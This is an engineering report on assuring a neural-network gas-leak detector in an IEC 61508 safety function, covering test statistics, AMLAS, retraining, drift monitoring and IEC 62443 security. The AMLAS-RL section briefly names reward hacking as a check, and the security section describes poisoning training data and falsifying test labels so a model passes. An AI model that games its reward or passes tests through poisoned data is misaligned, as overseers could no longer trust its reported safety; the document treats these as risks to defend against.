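One proposed rule counts test failures as evidence, using Bayesian inference to update an initial assumption about the failure probability after each result. If that assumption treats every failure probability as equally likely, a system that fails on the 1,000th demand needs 5,635 further successes after repair, while one that fails on the 4,602nd, the last demand planned, needs only 2,033.

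The rule does not account for repairs that introduce new faults. This is a serious limitation for a neural network, because retraining can make it miss leaks it used to detect.

The number of successful tests needed also depends on what the assessor assumes about the failure probability before testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many tests would support a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. If all failure probabilities are equally likely at the start, 4,602 successes without a failure are enough. A more cautious assessor might state only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three ranges, and assume the worst within those limits. In the paper's examples, that assessor needs between 39,000 and 47,000 successes. With one failure, the totals rise to 9,229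 and between 52,000 and 63,000 respectively. For some initial beliefs, no number of later successes is enough after one failure.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule holds only if the tests are independent and drawn from real operating conditions, the labels are correct, and the model does not change. For Ladkin and Littlewood, the second condition means that test inputs must have the same distribution as inputs in future use. They also require engineers to rule out hidden influences. In one case they describe, a developer assured the assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

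Test leaks do not represent real operating conditions if they omit a rare leak type. Suppose one leak in 50 comes from a cracked weld and forms a thin jet that the model never detects. The model then misses at least 2% of leaks, five times its limit, but it can still detect all 748 test leaks if the manufacturer's library contains no such jets. A random sample of 748 real leaks would include about 15 jets, and the chance of it including none would be less than one in a million.

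Several very rare leak types can together cause the same problem. If the model always misses five types that each account for one leak in 1,000, its miss rate is 0.5%, which exceeds the limit. Even a random sample of 748 leaks would contain, on average, fewer than four from these five types combined.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that most image test sets are not random samples. Their creators choose categories and then fill them with whatever images they can find, which survey researchers call quota sampling. A larger set collected in this way can repeat the same bias. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random sampling may be possible where some process produces every relevant image, such as all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year. A manufacturer that releases gas from points it has chosen does not have a process that produces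 every relevant image.

Tests are not independent if the developer counts several images of one release as separate tests. Independence may also fail if the detector compares successive images and so retains information from earlier ones. In that case, engineers can treat the whole release, from clear air to the alarm, as one test and reset the detector before the next. Salako and Muhammad cite research showing that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

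Correct labels matter because the test must count every leak the model misses. If the people who label recordings overlook one leak in 100, and the model misses the same ones, the test could show no misses although the true miss rate is 1%. Controlled releases avoid this problem because the engineers know when they opened the valve. The model and the software that prepares its images must also stay the same after testing, so a version compressed to fit the plant's computer needs its own test.

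### Why a test accuracy is not a PFD

The accuracy figure a developer might report for a leak detector counts missed leaks and false alarms together. If 9,900 of 10,000 test images show no leak, a model that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate but misses every leak.

Accuracy is also usually measured per image, whereas a PFD is measured per demand. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) connects the two for an aircraft that has to recognise a sign while taxiing. The safety analysis allows the model to miss the sign in fewer than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The model processes several images of the sign, and the system requires a minimum number of detections to confirm it. If the system took five images and needed three detections, a miss rate of 2.7% per image would meet this limit if the misses were independent. But if the misses always occurred together,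 for example because glare spoiled all five images, the system would fail in 2.7% of operations, which is 135 times the limit.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, notes that AI models are typically built to reach 80–99% accuracy and concludes that this is too low to meet the hazard rates required for a SIL. The conclusion is probably right, but accuracy and hazard rate are not directly comparable. A model that processes ten camera images a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 errors an hour. The hazard rate depends on how many of those errors cause the model to miss an obstacle for long enough to cause an accident.

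More frequent proof tests lower a valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD), but they do not change how many leaks the model misses. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) notes that the PFD accounts for proof tests and diagnostics, and *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* contrasts this hardware-oriented average with the constant failure probability used to model software. Engineers can still add the valve's PFD to the model's figure to estimate the chance that the next leak goes undetected, but only if the model's figure is a miss rate per leak, with a stated confidence.

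### Building the assurance case with AMLAS

Test results need an argument that connects them to the hazard. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) provides a pattern for that argument at each of six stages. The team fills in the pattern with its evidence and returns to an earlier stage if a requirement is not met. The right-hand column applies the stages to the leak detector.

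| Stage | Work | Leak detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Describe the system and its surroundings; allocate safety requirements to the learned component | The component must detect dangerous leaks in this hall |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate those into requirements that developers can implement | Miss fewer than 0.4% of leaks above 0.1 kg per second; respond within ten seconds |
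| 3. Data management | Set and justify the data requirements; create the datasets | Record seal leaks during start-up; separate training and test releases |
| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models, test them internally and log the design choices | Explain the choice of network and why the team rejected other versions |
| 5. Model verification | Have an independent team test or analyse the chosen model | Test the frozen model on 748 leaks unknown to the developers |
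| 6. Model deployment | Integrate the model, test the system in operational scenarios and log erroneous outputs | Release gas in the hall and check that the valves close |

In this order, the developer must justify the requirements and data before knowing the final result. However, AMLAS assumes that the requirements entering stage 1 are correct. If the hazard analysis overlooked the thin jets from cracked welds, the team could complete all six stages without noticing.

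Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that producing the evidence is complex and resource-intensive, that AMLAS focuses on the period before deployment, and that it has little tool support. Although they propose their own framework, these criticisms are fair for a plant that would have to maintain the safety case for 20 years.

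### The extension to reinforcement learning

AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A compressor controller might instead be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, guided by a reward for good results. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, because each action changes the data the model receives next.

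In 2025, Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The main change is in stage 3, which produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of datasets. The four data properties then apply to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating conditions. Stage 4 includes designing the reward. The team must also check for reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward through undesirable behavior.

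A demonstration of the method used a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. After training, the developers ran 1,000 tests. The verification team then ran 500 tests with random starting positions and 250 that began near the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
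|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones, average | No more than 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions that end in a collision | No more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advised returning to stage 3 and did not carry out stage 6. The demonstration shows that targeted tests can reveal a weakness that random tests miss.

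The study is less convincing as a demonstration of safety. The 60.2% success rate in 1,000 tests is compatible with a true rate of about 58%, so it does not show that the component meets the required 60%. The requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones during each mission, but the researchers reported an average, which can stay below the limit of 20 even if many missions exceed it. A collision limit of 10% would also be far too lenient for most industrial vehicles. The researchers plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

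### Robustness tests and formal verification

In a robustness test, engineers alter inputs slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. For the leak detector, they might darken each recording, blur it or simulate dirt on the lens. Ten altered copies of each of the 748 test recordings would give them 7,480 more robustness tests but still only 748 independent leaks. The extra results can expose a weakness, but engineers cannot count them when applying the failure-free rule.

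Formal verification replaces a sample of inputs with a mathematical proof that covers all inputs in a stated range. Consider a tiny network that combines two gas sensor readings, a and b:

score = max(0, a + b) − max(0, a − b)

The alarm sounds at a score of 30 or more. The engineers want to prove that it always sounds when both readings are between 20 and 100. A quick method calculates the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 40 and 200, and the second, which is subtracted, lies between 0 and 80. The method therefore gives −40 as the lowest possible score, so it fails to prove that the network is safe, even though it is.

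An exact method splits the problem into two cases. If a is greater than b, the score is 2b. Otherwise it is a + b. The score is at least 40 in both cases, so the alarm always sounds. Each such unit in a network can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by combining quick estimates with selective case splitting, but the work still grows rapidly with the size of the network and the range of inputs.

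Formal verification is most useful for simple learned controllers and for the rules of a conventional supervisor. Engineers can sometimes check the whole operating range of a small controller with a few inputs, such as pressure, flow and valve position. For cameras, proofs generally cover only small changes to particular images. A proof that no 1% change in brightness will make a detector miss one recorded plume does not cover the same plume behind steam, and nobody can define "every dangerous leak" as a range of pixel values.

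The AMLAS-RL demonstration used model checking, a simpler approach. The verification team reduced the vehicle's state to a few quantities, such as its remaining energy and its distance from the obstacle, and estimated the transitions between states from 5,000 simulated trials. The software then calculated results that are exact for this reduced model but depend on the trials and the simplification.

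The property to be proved must also be correct. The team's formulas, as printed, swap the codes for a collision and an arrival, so they would require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision. The reported results suggest this is only a misprint, but a model checker would verify the wrong property in the same way as the right one.

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) noted that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods at high SILs but gives no method for applying them to neural networks. ISO/IEC is preparing TS 42119-3, a specification with guidance on formal methods, simulation and evaluation for AI systems. It was still unpublished in April 2026.

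### Can statistics replace the prescribed methods?

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, IEC 61508 does not require developers to demonstrate the reliability of their software. They say this seems odd, because part of a safety function's numerical target applies to the software that carries out the function. They know of very few projects that have adequately demonstrated that their software meets its share of the target, and believe that such demonstrations should be routine.

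*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that rigorous development techniques are not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Two teams could follow the same procedures and produce detectors with very different miss rates, and only tests of the finished models would reveal the difference.

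In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Ladkin and Littlewood write that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, its most demanding level, yet recognises that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way. They consider the standard's guidance on the subject sparse and sometimes misleading. They also report that many developers want to enter their operating hours into a formula and read off a SIL without checking whether the formula's conditions hold.

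IET considers it unlikely that testing alone can demonstrate the failure rates in functional safety standards, and calls for additional arguments, such as analytical ones. The figures for SIL 3, SIL 4 and most high-demand functions support this view. But at SIL 1 and SIL 2 in low-demand operation, a few hundred tests may be enough, which a manufacturer could afford. The main difficulty there is showing that the tests resemble real demands.

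Goldman and Tsotsos propose shifting effort from test scores to assessing how a model reaches its decisions. This could reveal, for example, that a leak detector reacts to the test team's equipment instead of the gas. But the assessment does not produce a failure probability, and explanations of neural networks can be misleading.

The reactor case shows how the two kinds of evidence can work together. The parties agreed that a simulator could produce representative demands and that they could judge each response correctly. Even so, the licence relied on qualitative arguments, the statistical test was a voluntary addition, and the system had a simple backup that used no software.

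For the leak detector, the prescribed methods should still apply to the inference code. Statistical evidence could reasonably support the learned parameters at SIL 1, and perhaps at SIL 2, if the developer and the assessor agree in advance on what counts as a representative leak. This would depart from how IEC 61508 usually treats systematic failures, so the assurance case would have to justify it openly. At SIL 3, the model would need about 3,000 successful tests even if the hardware used none of the failure budget, and one overlooked leak type that accounts for one leak in 1,000 could use up the whole budget.

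## Keeping approval when the model or the plant changes

The leak detector's 748 successful tests apply to one set of parameters in one compressor hall. Both are likely to change over the plant's life, and the kind of change determines how much of the test evidence is still valid.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence the plant loses |
|---|---|---|
| The plant drifts around a frozen model | The model is still the one that engineers tested | Reason to believe that future leaks will resemble the test leaks |
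| The developer retrains the model offline and replaces it | Tests of the inference code, hardware and valves | Test results for the old parameters |
| The model learns online | Tests of the inference code, hardware and valves | All results for the model after its first update, and a fixed version to retest |

When the plant drifts, nobody touches the detector, so the loss is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, a model that missed 1% of leaks in steam and none in clear air had an overall miss rate of 0.1% when 10% of leaks occurred in steam, and 0.8% when 80% did. A new steam line could therefore push the miss rate above its 0.4% limit without any change to the model's parameters. Less visible changes can also matter, and Flehmig's 2024 SafeSec slides list changes to the software that supplies the model's data, such as a camera update that sharpens the images.

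Offline retraining is easier to notice than online learning because somebody has to install the new version. A model that learns online may change within a day of passing its tests.

### How the standards handle a modification

Clause 7.8 of IEC 61508-3 governs changes to safety software. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers of device software, breaks the clause down into checks. Together they give this procedure:

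1. Someone requests the change, stating the reason, the scope and the hazards it may affect.
2. An authorised person approves the request before anyone changes the software.
3. The team analyses the impact on safety and identifies the affected modules, the affected documents and the tests to repeat.
4. If the change affects functional safety, the team returns to the appropriate phase of the software lifecycle.
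5. The team plans the work, including who will do it, how they will verify it and how much of the system they will revalidate.
6. The team re-verifies the changed and affected modules, revalidates the complete system and runs regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works.
7. The team records the change, with references to the request, the impact analysis and the test results.

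The 61508 Association also looks for a second approval after the impact analysis, because the first comes before anyone has studied the effects of the change in detail. The plan should cover every site that runs the software.

exida's *So What's an Impact Analysis*, from a safety certification company, adds that the analysis should find the root cause of a problem instead of describing a quick patch. For the leak detector, a missed leak could come from a gap in the training data, a wrong label or a camera that somebody moved, and only some of these call for retraining.

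Plants follow a similar procedure when changing a safety instrumented system. According to ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, a competent person or team writes the impact assessment, and another competent, independent person reviews and approves it. If the change could affect safety, work restarts at the first lifecycle phase affected. For a new version of the leak detector, the manufacturer would follow the IEC 61508 procedure to modify its product, and the plant would then follow the IEC 61511 procedure to modify its safety system.

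The third edition of IEC 61508 is unlikely to make much difference here. In its 2025 draft of Part 3, IEC returned the Annex A requirements on modification to their 2010 status and clarified them, along with those on regression testing.

These procedures start with a request, so they miss changes that nobody requests, such as a lens getting dirty. A new steam line goes through the plant's change procedure, but its designers may not know that the detector works best in clear air. The manufacturer can help by stating in the product's safety manual that changes to lighting, cameras, pipework, ventilation and gas composition can affect the detector.

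### Why retraining makes impact analysis hard

Engineers can lower the conventional trip's limit from 20% to 15% of the lower explosive limit by changing one constant. They can find every line of code that uses it and show that the voting and timing modules are unaffected.

Retraining doesn't allow this, even in a tiny model. Suppose a detector calculates

score = w₁ × contrast + w₂ × flicker

and raises the alarm at a score of 1 or more. Both weights start at 1. A gas leak at night has a contrast of 0.9 and a flicker of 0.2, so it scores 1.1 and sets off the alarm. A harmless steam plume with a contrast of 1.0 and a flicker of 0.1 also scores 1.1, which is a false alarm. To correct it, a training step reduces w₁ to 0.85 and w₂ to 0.985. The steam plume now scores 0.95 and no longer triggers the alarm, but the night leak scores 0.96, so the detector misses it.

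The team changed the model to fix a problem with steam, and the change caused a problem with leaks at night. Retraining a network can alter all of its millions of parameters, and no engineer can trace which leaks each alteration affects. Retraining only the last layer changes fewer parameters but can still affect every answer, because every answer passes through that layer. The team therefore has to conclude in its impact analysis that the change may affect everything the model does, and repeat the whole validation.

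The analysis can still limit the work on the rest of the system. If the new version uses the same inference code, computer and interfaces, the team can keep the evidence for those and repeat only the integration tests. It can also compare the old and new training data to decide which conditions need extra tests.

The team then has to decide which phase to return to, but the phases of IEC 61508 don't include collecting data or training a model. An annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers some help by mapping the AI lifecycle in ISO/IEC 5338 to the lifecycle in IEC 61508. If the detector missed a leak type that the hazard analysis had overlooked, the team should go back to that analysis. If the requirements already covered the leak but the recordings did not, the team can start with the data.

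### A worked drift detector

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate suggest monitoring the output of a predictive-maintenance model with statistical process control, a set of methods from quality control. One of these methods, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), can also monitor the leak detector's inputs.

Suppose a program measures the average brightness of the same view of the hall once a day. During validation, the mean was 120 and the standard deviation 4. The program converts each day's brightness x into a shortfall in standard deviations, z = (120 − x)/4, and updates a running total:

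S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 makes the total ignore small variations, and the maximum keeps it from falling below zero on bright days. The program raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. If dust starts to collect on the lens on day 3, the readings might look like this:

| Day | Brightness | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 121 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 114 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
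| 4 | 115 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 113 | 1.75 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 112 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 114 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes on day 7, although no single reading is more than two standard deviations below the mean. With these settings, the program takes about ten days on average to detect a lasting drop of one standard deviation. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, it also raises a false alarm about once every 930 days, so a plant that monitored 20 such quantities could expect one every six or seven weeks. Readings in a real hall will probably not be independent, because one steamy day often follows another.

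### What the drift detector cannot see

An alarm from this program means that the images have changed, but the model may still detect every leak, even through a dusty lens. Failing to raise an alarm when the model has become less reliable is more dangerous. If the plant switches to a gas that absorbs less infrared light at the wavelength the cameras record, images of the hall without a leak look the same as before. The drift detector therefore raises no alarm, and the model may miss the next leak.

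Even a far more sophisticated input monitor would have this blind spot. Almost all images from a working plant show no leak, so they can't be used to tell whether leaks still look the way they did in the tests.

Other methods monitor the model's errors directly. In the early drift detection method, which ISO/IEC lists by name, a program counts the decisions between consecutive errors and raises an alarm when errors become more frequent. In its original form, the method needs 30 errors before it can detect drift. With one dangerous leak every five years and a miss rate of 0.4%, 30 missed leaks would take 37,500 years to accumulate.

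Technicians can confirm false alarms much sooner, but false alarms are a poor substitute. If the model becomes less sensitive, it raises fewer of them, so the method would show an improvement even though the model was missing more leaks.

Test releases are the most direct remedy. A monthly release can't confirm a miss rate of 0.4%, but it can reveal a serious deterioration. If the model started to miss half of all leaks, monthly releases would reveal this after two months on average. At a miss rate of 5%, more than ten times the limit, it would take 20 months. Fifty plants that used the same model and pooled their results would find a common fault of that size in less than a month, but they could still overlook a problem specific to one hall.

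### A controlled update

When monitoring or a plant change shows that the model needs retraining, the team can follow the steps below, which combine the modification procedure with the tests a learned component needs.

Before training, the team records the current version's parameters, training and test data, code and settings. The record should also include the order of the training data, because that order can change a network's behaviour. The 61508 Association (2023) expects the manufacturer to keep master copies of released software and data throughout the software's operational lifetime, which for a process plant could mean storing the training recordings for 20 years.

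The team also sets the acceptance limits before it sees any results. For the leak detector, the limits could be zero misses in 748 new leaks, a response within ten seconds, and at most two false alarms a year.

In the regression test, the new version has to detect the leaks that earlier versions detected. The team should compare it with the original version as well as the one it replaces. Suppose the original misses 0.2% of leaks, and the team accepts any new version that misses at most 0.1 percentage points more than its predecessor. After 12 updates, the miss rate could be 1.4%, even though every update met the rule.

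The acceptance test uses leaks that the developers have never seen. After the test, a leak can join the regression set, but it no longer counts as new evidence because the developers may have adjusted the model to it.

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise operators to test first on separate infrastructure, then on realistic equipment that isn't part of production, and only then in the live plant. There, the new version can run in parallel with the old one. It receives the same images, and the plant logs its decisions, but it can't stop the compressor. This reveals crashes, delays and false alarms. After three months without a false alarm, operators could conclude with 95% confidence only that there are fewer than 12 a year, and they would have learned almost nothing about missed leaks.

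The manufacturer can then release the version in stages, for example at one plant for a month before the other 19. A month at one plant adds little statistical evidence, but a gross fault would affect only that plant. Two versions are in service during this period, so the manufacturer has to record which plant runs which.

The team should also approve the conditions for rollback in advance, such as two unexplained trips in a week. Rollback is safe only if the old version is still valid. If the team retrained the model because of a new steam line, the old version still has the weakness the update was meant to correct, so the plant should rely on its conventional trip instead. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommend thresholds for returning to systems without AI. An urgent security patch may leave no time for much of this sequence.

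### Twelve chances a year to pass

Frequent updates weaken the acceptance test even if every update faces new leaks. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a model every month, and each version must detect 299 new test leaks without a miss, the number that supports a miss rate below 0.01 with 95% confidence. A version with a true miss rate of exactly 0.01 passes with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. If all twelve versions in a year are that poor, the chance that at least one passes is

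1 − (1 − 0.0495)¹² = 0.46

The manufacturer would discard the versions that failed and install the one that passed. After two years of monthly attempts, the chance rises to 70%.

Versions much worse than the limit rarely pass. If twelve versions each have a miss rate of 0.02, the chance that at least one passes is about 3%. The versions wrongly accepted through repeated testing are therefore mostly just slightly worse than the limit, which matters most where the failure budget has no margin.

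| Acceptance rule | New tests for each version | Chance of accepting at least one version with a miss rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve versions a year, no correction | 299 | 46% a year |
| Four versions a year, no correction | 299 | 18% a year |
| One version a year | 299 | 5% a year |
| Twelve versions a year, with the 5% divided equally among them | 546 | Just under 5% a year |
| Any number of versions, with half of the remaining 5% allowance spent on each | 368 for the first, then about 69 more each time | Under 5% over the product's life |

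Dividing the 5% among twelve versions takes 546 test leaks per version, or 6,552 a year. The stricter test also rejects more good versions. A model that misses only one leak in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing the 299-leak test and a 42% chance of failing the 546-leak test.

The easiest remedy is to submit fewer versions. The developers can train as many as they like, compare them on their own data, and put one a year through the acceptance test. The assessor also needs a record of every version submitted, because a pass after eleven failures is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

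### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Starting again from zero also wastes information, since a lightly retrained model probably resembles its predecessor. The Bayesian methods described earlier can take this into account. If all miss rates are equally likely at the start, the probability that the true rate exceeds p after n successes is

(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹

For the leak detector's limit of 0.004, this falls below 5% after 747 successes. Suppose the old version detected all 748 of its test leaks. The number of new tests the retrained version needs depends on what the assessor assumes about retraining.

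| Assumption about retraining | New leaks to detect without a miss |
|---|---|
| The old results count in full | 0 |
| There is a 50% chance that retraining did no harm; otherwise, every miss rate is equally likely | 66 |
| The old results count as half as many tests | 373 |
| There is a 50% chance that retraining did no harm; otherwise, the miss rate is now 0.8% | 448 |
| The old results do not count | 747 |

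If the old results count in full, the team could install a retrained model without testing it, which is unacceptable. The rows with 66 and 448 tests both assume an even chance that retraining did no harm, and differ only in how badly they assume a harmful retraining damages the model. If it usually ruins the model, a short test will reveal the damage. But a model that now misses 0.8% of leaks, twice the limit, has a 59% chance of passing 66 tests.

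These calculations also assume that the plant has not changed since the old tests and that the new test leaks are representative. The first assumption is often false, because a change in the plant is often the reason for retraining.

A manufacturer could support its assumption with its own history. Thirty harmless retrainings in a row would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in ten does harm. This holds only if each version was tested enough to reveal a small deterioration and the next retraining is of the same kind. Until manufacturers have such records, giving the old results a modest fraction of their full weight, fixed before the new tests, is easier to defend than a calculation that cuts the number of tests by 90%.

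### Pre-approved change plans

A manufacturer that updates its model every year may not want to negotiate each change from the beginning. US medical device regulation offers a precedent. Under a law passed in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each.

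FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the August 2025 version keeps them. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented equivalent for the leak detector.

| Part of the plan | FDA's recommended content | Leak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, how often they will occur, and whether they are automatic and the same for all devices | Retrain once a year on new recordings from the same hall, cameras and gas |
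| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and installing updates | Collect recordings after each plant change; require no misses in 748 new leaks; run in parallel for three months |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the effect of all of them together | Consider whether training on more steam could cause misses at night |

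The protocol can specify triggers for retraining, such as observed drift or a certain amount of new data. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which prevents the gradual deterioration described above. If the manufacturer can't fix a version that fails its acceptance criteria, it records the failure and doesn't release the change.

The manufacturer may repeat a performance test if a root-cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when a test camera breaks. But a team under pressure can find an unrelated cause for many failures, so a plan for a safety function should count and limit the repeats.

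A manufacturer can't use the plan to change its device's purpose. FDA believes most changes to the conditions for which a device is indicated are too difficult to assess in advance. By analogy, the leak detector's plan could cover more recordings from the same hall but not a move to an outdoor site.

FDA can also enforce the plan. A device that deviates from it would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. IEC publishes voluntary standards and has no such powers, so enforcement would depend on certifiers, contracts and national regulators.

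IEC 61508 may already leave some room for such a plan. A team must start each modification with an authorised request, under procedures it set out during safety planning. An assessor could approve those procedures once, including the acceptance limits, and then let an authorised person at the manufacturer approve each update that follows them. The team would still need an impact analysis and test results for each one. This is only one reading of the standard, and another assessor could insist on reviewing every version.

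A dependable IEC version would need clear rules on several points that the medical plan doesn't settle for a process plant:

- The plan should set a total allowance for wrongly accepting a bad version and the number of versions that share it.
- Someone other than the developer should hold the unseen test leaks.
- The plant operator, who is responsible for the safety instrumented system, should be able to refuse or postpone an update.
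- The plan should expire when the plant changes in a way that it doesn't cover.

Medical device manufacturers also have a steady supply of correct answers, because hospitals can often confirm a diagnosis later. Gas plant operators rarely find out what their detector missed, so their plan has to rely much more on releasing gas deliberately to test it.

ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 would be a natural place for rules on change plans and online learning. Its planned scope, as published by ISO/IEC, includes requirements on processes and methods for AI within a safety function, but neither topic appears in it.

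### Whether any standard permits online learning

No functional safety standard in force in December 2026 gives developers a practical way to use online learning inside a safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not explicitly forbid it, but every modification needs an impact analysis and prior authorisation, and a model that changes its own parameters every hour would make 8,760 modifications a year. Plants face the same obstacle under IEC 61511.

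ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains no requirements, so it can't authorise online learning. It warns that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation. EU machinery law has its own rules for "self-evolving" systems.

The leak detector could get worse if its model kept learning in service. At one image per second, it processes about 158 million images in five years. If the only dangerous leak in that time lasts ten minutes, 600 of those images show gas, or one in 263,000, so the model would learn almost entirely from images without gas. If it used its own answers as labels, it would also treat every missed leak as an example of "no leak" and become more likely to miss the next one.

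The FDA is more open to automatic updates. It says it will consider plans that include them and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. This could work in industry if the boundaries are narrow enough to test. For example, a gas sensor might slowly adjust its zero point to the air it normally measures, by at most 3 percentage points of the lower explosive limit. An alarm set at 20% could then sound as late as 23%. Engineers can check that 23% is still safe, however the sensor adjusts within that boundary. Without the boundary, the sensor could gradually adjust to a slowly growing leak as if it were normal air.

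Nobody can set such a boundary for the parameters of a camera network, because a small change to them can have an unknown effect on which leaks it detects. The plant can still get much of the benefit by letting a copy of the model learn from live data without control over the compressor. Once a year, the team can freeze that copy and run the same acceptance tests on it as on any other retrained version.

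## Securing learned components under ISA/IEC 62443, and the clash with safety approval

The leak detector's 748 successful tests show how rarely it misses a leak when nobody is trying to deceive it. But attackers do target safety equipment. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems* lists TRITON among notable attacks. This malware was aimed at safety controllers and struck a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. A learned detector gives attackers new targets, such as its training data and the scene in front of its cameras.

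ISA/IEC 62443 is the main series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It defines a control system to include the people, hardware, software and policies that can affect safe operation. By that definition, a computer that a plant uses to retrain its leak detector is part of the control system, even if it is in an office and not wired to the compressor.

### How the series works

Part 3-2 of the series tells a plant owner how to assess the risk of a cyberattack:

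1. Identify the system and its outside connections.
2. Make an initial estimate of the risk.
3. Divide the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with common security requirements, and a conduit is the communication path between zones.
4. Compare the initial risk with the risk the owner can tolerate.
5. If the risk is too high, assess each zone and conduit in detail and set a target security level for it.
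6. Write down the resulting requirements and assumptions.
7. Obtain the owner's approval.

The owner chooses the method for estimating risk. Part 3-2 requires or recommends keeping assets such as safety-related equipment, wireless devices and anything connected through an external network separate from the rest.

A security level (SL) describes the attacker that a zone or component should resist. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

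| SL | Attacker | Example for the leak detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | A technician loads an old model version by mistake |
| 2 | Simple means, few resources, general skills, low motivation | A former employee logs in with a password that still works |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, knowledge of control systems | A criminal group replaces the model file to extort money |
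| 4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of control systems, high motivation | A state-backed group spends months altering the training data |

These levels look like SILs but are unrelated to them. Unlike a SIL, SL 2 has no associated failure probability, and a SIL 2 detector may need SL 1 or SL 4, depending on who might attack it. The levels also depend on a judgement about attackers' skills, which can go out of date. Belliardi lists attackers' use of AI among the new challenges, and an AI model can give a low-skilled attacker knowledge of control systems that they would once have lacked.

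Seven foundational requirements organise the technical rules:

| Foundational requirement | Example for the leak detector |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | The computer that runs the model accepts only known people and devices |
| Use control | A technician can view alarms but cannot replace the model |
| System integrity | The computer detects an altered model file |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot copy the model or the recordings |
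| Restricted data flow | Recordings leave the plant by one controlled path |
| Timely response to events | Somebody learns of a failed login soon enough to act |
| Resource availability | A flood of network traffic does not stop leak detection |

A component has a separate security level (SL) for each foundational requirement, so a camera could reach SL 3 for system integrity but only SL 1 for data confidentiality.

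Suppliers follow Parts 4-1 and 4-2. Part 4-1 covers secure development and requires a threat model that includes data flows, trust boundaries and possible attacks. Before release, the supplier must address the issues identified in the threat model. The supplier must also update the threat model periodically. For the leak detector, the threat model should start with the recordings, because one that starts with the finished model file would miss poisoned training data.

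Part 4-2 of IEC 62443, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), sets technical requirements for components. Part 2-3, a technical report since 2015, gives guidance on managing patches. IEC is turning it into a technical specification.

### Zones for the leak detector

Suppose the model can stop the compressor by itself. The cameras, the gas sensors and the inference device (the computer that runs the model) are then safety-related assets. One possible layout is:

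| Zone | Assets | What may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Cameras, gas sensors, inference device, logic solver | Approved model versions, installed by an authorised person |
| Plant data | Store of recordings | Copies of images from the safety zone |
| Training | Training computers and labelling tools | Recordings that match a signed list |
| Test | Unseen test leaks | Candidate model versions |
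| Release | Model repository | Versions that passed the acceptance test |

The training zone needs the same security level for integrity as the safety zone, because an attacker who controls the training can decide what the detector will miss. An owner might set the level too low because the training zone is far from the compressor.

The separate test zone keeps the recordings of unseen leaks away from both the developers and an attacker who has reached the training zone. If the training and test recordings were in one store, the attacker could falsify the labels in both, and the model could pass its test by giving the same wrong answers.

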